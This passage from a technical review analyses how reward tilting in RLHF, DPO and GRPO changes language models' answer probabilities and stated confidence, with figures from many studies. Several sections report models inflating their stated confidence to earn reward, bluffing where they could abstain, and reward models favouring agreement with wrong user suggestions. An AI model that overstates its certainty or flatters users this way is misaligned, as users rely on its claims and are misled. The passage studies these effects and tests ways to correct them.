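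That gives γ = 101. Even a reference confidence of 51% would become 98%. For nearly every question, the model would give the same answer nearly every time, and its calibration error would be close to its error rate. Tunstall and colleagues report an MMLU accuracy of 61% for the original Zephyr, so a fully certain model with that accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.39 on the chosen answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the DPO model significantly miscalibrated, which fits the direction tilting predicts but is a much weaker finding than near-total certainty. Chat models with published figures are generally well short of complete certainty. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.298 on MMLU, where complete certainty would have given 0.526. Qwen-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.141, where complete certainty would have given 0.429. These models were trained differently from Zephyr,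 so they can't show how far its distribution was sharpened, but they make a power of 101 hard to believe.

The most ordinary reason for such a mismatch is that correctness rarely decides which response in a preference pair is preferred. Zephyr's pairs come from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated the responses on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest average score as the preferred one and drew the other at random from the remaining three. According to the replication instructions, a few thousand of GPT-4's labels later turned out to be wrong.

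Suppose correctness decides only a share s of the comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, and the rest are decided at random. An answer that is right 70% of the time then wins a fraction 0.5 + 0.2s of its comparisons. To raise its probability from 70% to 89%, as a power of 2.5 would, the reward advantage divided by β must be 1.27. This requires s = 16% with β = 0.1, and only 1.6% with β = 0.01. A preference for correct answers too weak to notice in the data would therefore be enough to produce the distortion Kadavath and colleagues saw.

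So the failure of γ = 101 is stronger evidence against the assumption about the pairs than against tilting. The expected shape also changes. When s is small, the reward advantage of the top answer is roughly 2s(2p − 1), which is 2s times its average advantage under the exact reward with unlearnable answers. The curve should then level off at high confidence instead of following the straight line.

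Stopping training early could also leave the model less sharp than the formula predicts. The model card gives some evidence against this, at least for ordinary chat responses. On held-out pairs, the average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses rose from 0.47 at step 100 to 1.02 at step 400 and ended at 1.00. With a margin of 1 on every pair, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. They chose it 75% of the time, so the margin is about the right size for the preferences. However, the margin levelled off while the learning rate was falling towards zero, which would flatten any curve.

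A margin of 1 at β = 0.01 means that the log-odds between the two responses shifted by 100 in total, spread over hundreds of tokens of style, structure and content. One unit of that shift, applied to a factual answer, would raise confidence in it from 70% to 86%, and five units would raise it to 99.7%. We can therefore infer very little about confidence in answers from β and the average margin unless we know where in the response the shift occurred.

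The two Zephyr recipes allow an easy further test. If both runs reached their optimum on equivalent preferences, the log-odds of answers should have moved ten times as far with β = 0.01 as with β = 0.1. The runs' similar chat scores don't show whether this happened. The comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of β, because the later recipe also corrected preference labels and fixed a fault that had cut training short.

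### Reweighting the reference model's own samples

A direct test would take the reward model and β from an actual RLHF run and compute the tilted distribution without training anything:

1. Sample many responses to each test question from the reference model.
2. Score every response with the reward model used in training.
3. Give each response a weight of exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.
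4. Add up the weights of the responses that give the same answer. The total is the tilted model's confidence in that answer.
5. Plot accuracy against this confidence, and compare the curve with those of the reference model and the RL-trained policy.

If 70 of 100 base-model samples give answer A and 30 give B, and the average exp(r/β) is 1.5 times as large for A's responses as for B's, tilting predicts a confidence in A of 105/135, or 78%. This calculation doesn't use the tuned policy, so the policy's measured confidence could differ from the prediction.

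Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the reweighting is practical. They sampled 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 128 prompts and scored them with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then applied the exponential weights and computed the resulting KL divergence and the reward under a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model. They studied how the achievable reward grows with the number of preference comparisons, and found nearly the same growth law for tilting as for picking the best of N samples. They didn't measure calibration, and they left training a policy with reinforcement learning to future work.

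The method becomes unreliable if the tilt is too strong. Reweighting a pool of N samples can't produce a KL divergence from the reference model greater than log N, which is 9.0 for 8,192 samples. Below a certain β, a handful of responses get nearly all the weight, so the estimated confidence depends on which responses were sampled. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses the matching sampling method, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This method approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, but if N is fixed and β shrinks, it approaches best-of-N, which picks the response with the highest reward. An experimenter who ignored this could blame the tilting formula for an error caused by having too few samples.

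Short answers avoid much of the problem. If the whole reply is one letter, there are only four responses to score, and multiplying each letter's reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalizing gives the tilted distribution exactly. But reward models are trained on full chat responses, so their scores for a bare "B" may mean little.

If the reweighted samples were as overconfident as the trained policy, tilting with that reward would explain the calibration loss. If they stayed calibrated while the policy didn't, the loss would seem to come from the training. But on new questions the calculation uses reward scores that the policy was never trained on, so a gap could also mean that those scores contain information the policy couldn't learn. Running the test on training prompts as well would help to distinguish these two explanations.

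No published study appears to have compared calibration in this way. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes a similar comparison between sharpening, sampling from a tilted target and reinforcement learning on a task reward, but it reports accuracy rather than calibration. In its tests on 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening during sampling could compete with reinforcement learning on the task reward, while training a model to sharpen itself was highly unstable. An outside group could compare calibration this way on any open model whose developers have released the final policy, the reference checkpoint, the reward model and β.

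## Do reward models and graders favour confident answers?

A reward model scores the whole response, including any stated confidence. If a language model writes "Canberra. Confidence: 9/10", tilting changes the probability of the "9/10" according to how it affects the reward.

### How the tilt acts on a stated number

Suppose a reference model, asked how sure it is of an answer, writes 3, 6 or 9 out of 10 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The three responses earn the same reward apart from the number, which adds 0, 0.5 or 1. With β = 0.5, the tilt gives:

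| Stated number | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.62 |

The average stated number rises from 6.0 to 7.6. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the number rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones. If 60% of the answers are right, average confidence matched accuracy before the rise and is now 16 percentage points too high. With β = 0.1, the model writes 9 about 99% of the time.

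A tilt that strong also removes information. Suppose the model writes 3, 6 and 9 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on easy questions and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on hard ones, for averages of 7.2 and 4.8. The same rewards raise the averages to 8.2 and 6.3 with β = 0.5, and to 8.98 and 8.92 with β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the numbers are nearly the same for easy and hard questions, so their AUROC would be close to chance.

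If the reward ignores the number, exp(r/β) is the same for every number that could follow a given answer. It cancels in the renormalisation, which leaves

π\*(number | answer) = π₀(number | answer)

Reward tilting predicts different effects on the probability a model gives an answer and the confidence it states afterwards. A reward model that only reflects what the base model already knows can still sharpen answer probabilities, for example from 70% to 99%. The confidence stated after a given answer changes only if the reward depends on what the model states.

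### Do stated and sampled confidence come apart?

They often do in chat models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five of them on TriviaQA, on TruthfulQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Most of the providers gave no access to token probabilities, so this was really sampled confidence, based on ten samples per question. The ECEs were:

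| Model | TriviaQA, sampled / stated | SciQ, sampled / stated | TruthfulQA, sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

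Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases. This rose to 14 when the researchers asked for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the most likely one. That prompt also reduced GPT-4's error on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. The idea came from the finding that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.865 on this measure with sampled confidence and 0.793 with stated confidence.

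The tilt can account for the gap if the reward sharpened the distribution over answers but left stated confidence mostly unchanged. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure the same models' stated confidence before RLHF. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the opposite pattern in small open models on MMLU-Pro, where stated confidence was much the worse calibrated of the two measures.

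Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar split outside factual questions. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it picked A every time. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave the correct 70% and 30%, but the prompt had already stated those figures, so this required little more than copying.

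Their survey test is harder to dismiss. On 100 opinion questions, they compared GPT-4o's output with real survey results using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was 0.46 when the model answered as one imagined respondent after another, and 0.22 when it described how the public would answer.

Jang and colleagues also followed the OLMo-2 models through training. The average distance between the distribution they asked for and the one the model produced was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. About 40% of the total increase came from SFT, before any reward was used.

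### Which wordings earn high scores?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewards depend on stated confidence by editing responses and scoring them again. They used RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random high number (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to each response.

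They tested ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO, a chat model whose probabilities define a reward through the DPO formula. They also tested the reward model from their own Llama-3 training runs, before and after a repair described below. The table turns their counts into percentages:

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO | Llama-3 reward model | The same, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
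| Original pair: better response scores higher | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Better response with both numbers: high number scores higher | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Worse response with both numbers: high number scores higher | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Worse response with high number against better response with low: worse scores higher | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

Scoring "9" above "2" is reasonable after a good response but a bias after a bad one, and both unrepaired reward models showed this bias about nine times in ten. These counts record only which response scored higher, not by how much. The last row gives some indication of the size of the bias. ArmoRM scored the worse response higher in 8% of pairs without numbers and in 59% with misleading numbers, so the numbers outweighed the difference in quality in roughly half of the pairs.

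Tulu-2-DPO shows a much weaker effect. Its reward reflects how far DPO raised a response's probability, so the 60% suggests that DPO shifted the odds towards high numbers only somewhat more often than away from them.

In every test with confidence numbers, both responses gave one, so the counts can't show whether high numbers are rewarded or low numbers are penalised relative to giving no number. An earlier experiment on wording suggests a penalty.

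Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score phrases that chat models use to express confidence, presented as replies to questions about capital cities (*Relying on the Unreliable*). Separately, 25 people saw the openings of such replies and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions were hard enough that few would already know the answer.

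| Wording | Example | Average reward | People relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's ..." | 4.03 | nearly 90% |
| Strengthened | "I'm certain it's ..." | 0.82 | nearly 90% |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's ..." | −1.86 | about 10% |

This reward model scored answers that asserted certainty well below plain ones, and hedged answers lower still, so it didn't favour confident language as such. The practical effect is still overconfidence, because people trusted a plain answer as much as one marked "certain".

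The preference data used to train the reward model is also biased against hedging, but far less strongly. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference that weak corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2 at most. The measured difference of 5.89 would mean people choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time. The reward model seems to greatly exaggerate the annotators' preference, perhaps because one-line quiz answers look little like the responses it was trained on.

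Tilting by these scores would make plain answers dominate and would also shift the balance between strengthened and hedged answers. Strengthened answers score 2.68 above hedged ones, so with β = 1 the tilt multiplies their relative odds by 14.6. A model that hedged four times as often as it used strengtheners would then use strengtheners 3.6 times as often as it hedged. Zhou and colleagues found a similar reversal in the GPT-3 family, where the base and SFT models hedged more and the RLHF model used more strengtheners. OpenAI trained that model with a different reward model, so the match in direction is suggestive, but the sizes of the shifts aren't comparable.

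The OpenAssistant model is old and weak, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in better reward models. It tested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking, on knowledge and reasoning questions. All five usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the right answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

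Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They computed the average difference between the reward models' internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that direction before computing the reward. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train any language models on the corrected rewards.

Rewards may not be the only source of the bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of confidence in training datasets and found that strengtheners were the majority in every one except Tülu 3's. A model could learn this bias from SFT on such text.

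### Does training on these rewards raise stated confidence?

Leng and colleagues first used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare public models before and after reward training. One pair was a Llama-3-8B model before and after PPO, and the other was Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. The SFT models' stated confidence was spread over the scale, while the reward-trained models mostly gave numbers near the top.

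They then trained their own models, starting from SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Ordinary PPO used 20,480 prompts, none of which asked the model to state its confidence. A second version asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and used the uncorrected reward model to judge those scores. Two more versions tried to correct the bias.

The first fix, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on pairs of identical responses with different confidence scores. It trains the model to reward the high-confidence version more if people preferred the response, and the low-confidence version more if they rejected it. This requires no answer key because it uses preference labels as a proxy for correctness.

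The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but removes the number before scoring, which gives a reward r̂. It also keeps a running average r̄ of earlier rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Higher stated confidence then raises the reward for a response that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. If the average score is 1, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 with a stated confidence of 10, but only 1 with a stated confidence of 0. A response that scores −1 gets −3 with a stated confidence of 10 and 1 with a stated confidence of 0.

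The tests covered six datasets, with direct answers and with chain of thought. Averaged over the datasets, the ECEs of stated confidence were as follows, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model and prompt | SFT | PPO | PPO, numbers scored | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 0.43 (51%) | 0.41 (54%) | 0.46 (54%) | 0.37 (54%) | 0.33 (54%) |
| Llama, chain of thought | 0.35 (58%) | 0.30 (64%) | 0.35 (64%) | 0.26 (66%) | 0.21 (66%) |
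| Mistral, direct | 0.40 (55%) | 0.40 (56%) | 0.41 (55%) | 0.33 (56%) | 0.35 (55%) |
| Mistral, chain of thought | 0.34 (62%) | 0.34 (63%) | 0.33 (64%) | 0.27 (63%) | 0.30 (64%) |

In Leng and colleagues' results, ordinary PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, which doesn't support their statement that it worsened calibration. Accuracy rose, and a model's calibration error shrinks when it gets more answers right while its stated confidence stays the same.

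If a model is overconfident at every level, as these errors suggest, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, the SFT models' stated confidence already averaged 93% to 96%, and ordinary PPO added about one percentage point in each of the four rows. So most of the stated overconfidence in these models was there before reward training. The small effect of PPO is roughly what tilting predicts, since the reward model was never given stated confidences to score.

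The best evidence that a biased reward raises stated confidence comes from two training runs that used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. With the biased reward model, Llama's average stated confidence rose to an estimated 99.7% with direct answers and 98.7% with chain of thought. With PPO-M, which used the repaired reward model, it was about 92%. The biased run also lowered AUROC with direct answers, from 0.55 in the SFT model to 0.51, as one would expect if nearly every response states the same confidence.

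Scoring the numbers raised Mistral's stated confidence by less than one point compared with ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for Mistral on different preference data, and that reward model may have had a weaker bias.

Both repairs lowered ECE, mostly by making the models state lower confidence. There was little or no loss of accuracy, and scores on two chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Average AUROC was 0.52 to 0.60 with the repairs and 0.54 to 0.58 with ordinary PPO, so stated confidence was barely better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

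The form of the two rewards may be part of the reason. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy that expects to beat the average even slightly maximizes its reward by writing 10, and one that expects to fall short does so by writing 0. PPO-M has a similar flaw. If a response looks 70% likely to be the preferred one, the repaired reward model fits its data best when it gives a high confidence score log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 more reward than a low one. With β = 0.1, the tilt would then multiply the odds of a high score by about 4,800. Neither reward trains a model to write 7 when it is right 70% of the time, as a proper scoring rule would.

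Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss and continued training a Mistral DPO model. This had more effect on the quality of the confidence scores. With direct answers, average AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.26. With chain of thought, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Ordinary DPO on the same additional responses, without the confidence comparisons, achieved more than half of that fall in ECE, so the new data accounts for much of the improvement.

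### Grading that makes guessing pay

A grader that scores only correctness can still encourage overconfidence. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. They argue that training models to do well on such tests trains them to bluff.

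The tilt formula shows how large the effect could be if the same grading served as a reward, as it can in RLVR. Suppose that on some questions the reference model says "I don't know" half the time and guesses the other half, and 20% of its guesses are right. If the policy can't learn the answers, guessing earns 0.2 more on average than abstaining. With β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model guesses 88% of the time.

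Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't follow from its formula.) With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, so a guess in the example above costs 0.6 points on average, and the tilted model guesses only 0.25% of the time.

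The argument is logically sound, but it is about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues don't compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. It also addresses whether a model will answer and doesn't predict the numerical confidence it would give for a guess. However, people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, so a guess stated without a hedge affects readers in much the same way as a confident claim.

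### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Reward models can also be sycophantic, giving higher rewards to answers that agree with the user's suggestion, and this could affect confidence. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where the model had scored the right answer highest. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models scored the wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Whenever subtracting a single direction from the activations reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

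It is still unclear whether such a reward damages calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the model's letter probabilities went from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the data don't show the collapse named in the title.

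The design could not have settled the question even if the effect had been larger. The reward mixed two biases, because it favoured agreement with an answer planted as the user's suggestion and also gave up to 0.5 for language expressing certainty. Sahoo describes the starting model as pretrained but also attributes its resistance to wrong suggestions to instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether the baseline was instruction-tuned. The test measured confidence on ordinary questions, which contain no suggestion, so a tilt that depends on the suggestion need not have changed the results.

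### Does a biased reward count against the theory?

The tilt formula can be used with any reward. If a reward model adds 1 for writing "9/10" and the odds of writing it grow by a factor of exp(1/β), the formula's prediction is correct even though the reward is badly chosen. The Llama runs support the formula in this sense, since the same training produced higher or lower stated confidence depending on which reward model scored the confidence numbers.

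The bias makes the Bayesian reading wrong, because that reading treats the reward as evidence about which response is true or good. For example, suppose the reference model is calibrated and 70% confident in one of two answers, the user suggests one of them, and the reward for agreeing triples that answer's odds. The model's confidence in its original answer rises to 87.5% if the user suggested it and falls to 44% if the user suggested the other.

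If users are right 75% of the time, independently of the model, the original answer is right at exactly these rates, and the tilted model is calibrated. If users do no better than chance, the original answer is right 70% of the time in both cases, and both confidences are wrong. The formula, the reward and β are the same under both assumptions about users, but the reward is biased only under the second, because it treats an uninformative suggestion as evidence.

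By the same standard, extra reward for high stated confidence is evidence only if it goes mainly to correct answers. Fein and colleagues checked this by appending "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recording which label scored best. The correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the five reward models. The better models' scores carry some information about correctness, but much less than would justify a tilt with a small β.

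If reward tilting did not explain the change, the tuned model's stated confidence would move against the rewards, or by much more or less than the factor exp(r/β) implies. No one seems to have published a test of the size of the shift, although the reweighting test from the previous section would be easy to run on stated confidence. With a fixed question and answer and a confidence scale from 0 to 10, there are only eleven versions to score, so a researcher could compute the tilted distribution exactly.

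## Does training actually arrive at the tilted distribution?

The tilt formula gives the optimal policy for a given reward, reference model and β. A real run can end at a different policy because it uses approximate gradients, finite data, a limited network and a finite number of steps. In the clearest example, the runs use the same reward and differ only in how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

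### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of "yes" for yes-or-no questions whose answers are partly random. The model stated several probabilities for each question, and each received a reward equal to its log score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

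They compared four ways of computing the advantage, which determines how strongly an update favours a sample. The four were PPO's, GRPO's, GRPO's without the division by the group's standard deviation, and leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group from each sample's reward.

The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden rate of "yes". The model was a table that held, for each category, the probabilities of 99 possible statements, from "1%" to "99%". In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether perturbing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and the outcomes came from laboratory data.

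| Method | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four. On the synthetic questions, the model trained with ordinary GRPO predicted 1% for every category with a true rate below half and 99% for every category above it. If the hidden rates are spread evenly, those below half average 25%, so a prediction of 1% is off by about 0.24, which is the measured ECE. The gene model's predictions were nearly as extreme. With an accuracy of 67%, a model that predicted only 1% or 99% would have an ECE of about 0.32.

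The bias arises because all the samples in a group face the same outcome. Let p be the true probability of "yes" and s a stated probability, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's statements when the outcome is yes and when it is no. The true advantage of stating s is

A(s) = p · (r(s, yes) − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (r(s, no) − μ₀)

Dividing by the standard deviation changes this to approximately

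A(s) ≈ (p/σ₁) · (r(s, yes) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) · (r(s, no) − μ₀)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads of a group's rewards under the two outcomes. The update is therefore the right one for a world in which the odds of "yes" are σ₀/σ₁ times their true value.

This has a simple form when the model's statements cluster tightly around some value c. The log score changes at a rate of 1/c if the outcome is yes and 1/(1 − c) if it is no, so σ₀/σ₁ equals c/(1 − c), and the odds that training aims for are

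p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model already states 70%. The target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or 84%. Once the model states 84%, the target moves to 93%, and so on. The stated probability never settles unless the true probability is exactly 50%. Replacing the log score with the Brier score wouldn't help, because the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is the same. Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback in their simulations, where the bias was larger when the policy was already more overconfident.

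Clipping, which limits how far each PPO or GRPO update can move a probability, made no noticeable difference. The synthetic results were nearly identical whether each batch was used for one update or ten, and whether the clipping threshold was loose (0.2) or very tight (0.001).

This experiment shows that a training algorithm can ruin calibration even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, but not that this happens in preference-based RLHF. In that setting, a reward model gives a response the same score every time, so there are no random outcomes for the division to reweight.

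The division has a different effect when rewards aren't random. It rescales the rewards for each prompt, but in the original version of GRPO it leaves the KL penalty alone, so it works like a change in β. Take the earlier example in which a program rewards correct answers, the policy can't learn which answers are correct, and p is the reference model's confidence and accuracy. The confidence q at which training settles then satisfies

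log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + ((2p − 1)/β) × S / (q(1 − q))

where S is the average standard deviation of a group's rewards. With groups of 16, the last factor is about 2 when the samples are evenly split and approaches 3.9 as they become unanimous. For p = 70% and exp(1/β) = 3, confidence settles at 89%, compared with 78% under the exact tilt. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that the division also raises confidence in ordinary RLVR. With a learned reward model, it would also magnify tiny score differences on prompts where all the responses score about the same.

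### Does the division always sharpen?

The runaway towards certainty depends on there being two outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and give probabilities for future events. Their Proposition 2 states that, for large groups and fixed evidence, GRPO's division has the same local effect as replacing the true probabilities q(k) with

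q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where σ_k is the spread of the rewards that the policy's forecasts would earn if outcome k happened, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the spreads are in the ratio 1:2:2, the distorted target is 67%, 20% and 13%, which is sharper. If the ratio is 2:1:1, the target is 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely. Since the spreads depend on the current policy, the target moves during training. The proposition describes a single update, so it doesn't establish where a whole run will end.

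Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened forecast scores but left the accuracy of the top outcome largely unchanged. Bereket and Leskovec's accuracy figures show the same pattern. But a forecast score can worsen because of poorer calibration or less informative forecasts, so this result is weaker evidence about calibration.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, did study where whole runs end. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer four-option prompts with one letter, which let them read its exact probabilities. The options were worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each sample also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other samples in its group that gave a different letter. There was no KL penalty. The table gives the final probability of the best option:

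| Group size | Predicted, no division | Predicted, with division | Trained model, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The trained models came within 0.01 of the numerical prediction. In both cases the division made the policy less concentrated, the opposite of its effect on yes-or-no forecasts. With groups of six, the division made almost no difference.

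Subtracting the group's average had a larger effect here. This step is harmless when a response's reward depends only on that response, as in ordinary RLHF and RLVR. But with a diversity bonus, a sample that differs from the others also raises their rewards, and this penalises the sample by raising the average subtracted from its own reward. By the paper's formulas, the best option has a probability of 54% at the reward's true optimum, but 87.5% under GRPO with groups of four and no division. With groups of two, the bonus has no effect.

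Gao and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. GRPO with two samples per question increased the squared error from 0.197 before training to 0.491. On 97% of the test questions, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. The model failed severely to match the target distribution, though that target was public opinion rather than the probability of being correct.

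They also prove that clipping doesn't move the points where training can settle. In simulations, reusing each batch of samples made policies slightly more concentrated. The total change in probability, summed over the answers, was at most 0.025 with four updates per batch and 0.074 with eight.

### When the network cannot represent the target

If a network can't represent the tilted distribution, the objective favours the policy with the smallest KL divergence from it. Dymetman argues that with right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, this policy tends to concentrate on a few accepted outputs. With these rewards, the expected reward is the share of outputs that are accepted, and when β is small, a slightly higher share can outweigh a large departure from the reference model.

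His five-output example, introduced earlier, shows the trade-off. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy gives the three accepted outputs 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Now compare two imperfect policies:

| Policy | Probabilities | Accepted | Distance from ideal | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 | 1.22 |

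The distance is total variation. The concentrated policy scores higher on the objective when β × (1.22 − 0.44) is less than 0.05, or when β is below about 0.064. A network that could represent only these two policies would then maximize the objective by giving 88% of the probability to a single output, although the broad policy is much closer to the ideal.

The example only ranks fixed candidates, but Dymetman also trained a tiny model. It generated strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the checker accepted a string if its first and last tokens matched. The model conditioned only on the previous token, so it couldn't use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal policy would have given almost half of its probability to the six accepted strings other than 000, 111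 and 222.

A larger version that could represent the ideal policy also collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the steep gain from producing accepted strings pulled it towards just one of them. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the final policy can depend on the path training takes as well as on the target.

These results concern diversity, and the effect on calibration depends on what the accepted outputs have in common. If every accepted output is a solution that reaches the right answer, a model that always writes the same solution is certain and correct, and therefore well calibrated.

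If the network can't learn the answers to some questions, training can produce overconfidence instead of underconfidence. In the earlier example with a perfect checker and a 70% confident reference model, a policy that learned each answer was underconfident, but one that couldn't tell the questions apart was overconfident.

### Training without a KL penalty

Dymetman notes that some recent work on RLVR drops the KL penalty. With a right-or-wrong reward, the objective then has no unique optimum, so there is no tilted distribution to predict. The policy that training reaches depends on the starting point and the updates.

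Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process for a simple policy that chooses directly among outcomes. Under idealised gradient ascent,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong answers have the other 50%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the log of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The likelier answer pulls ahead even though both earn the same reward. A tilt would have kept their ratio at 3 to 2.

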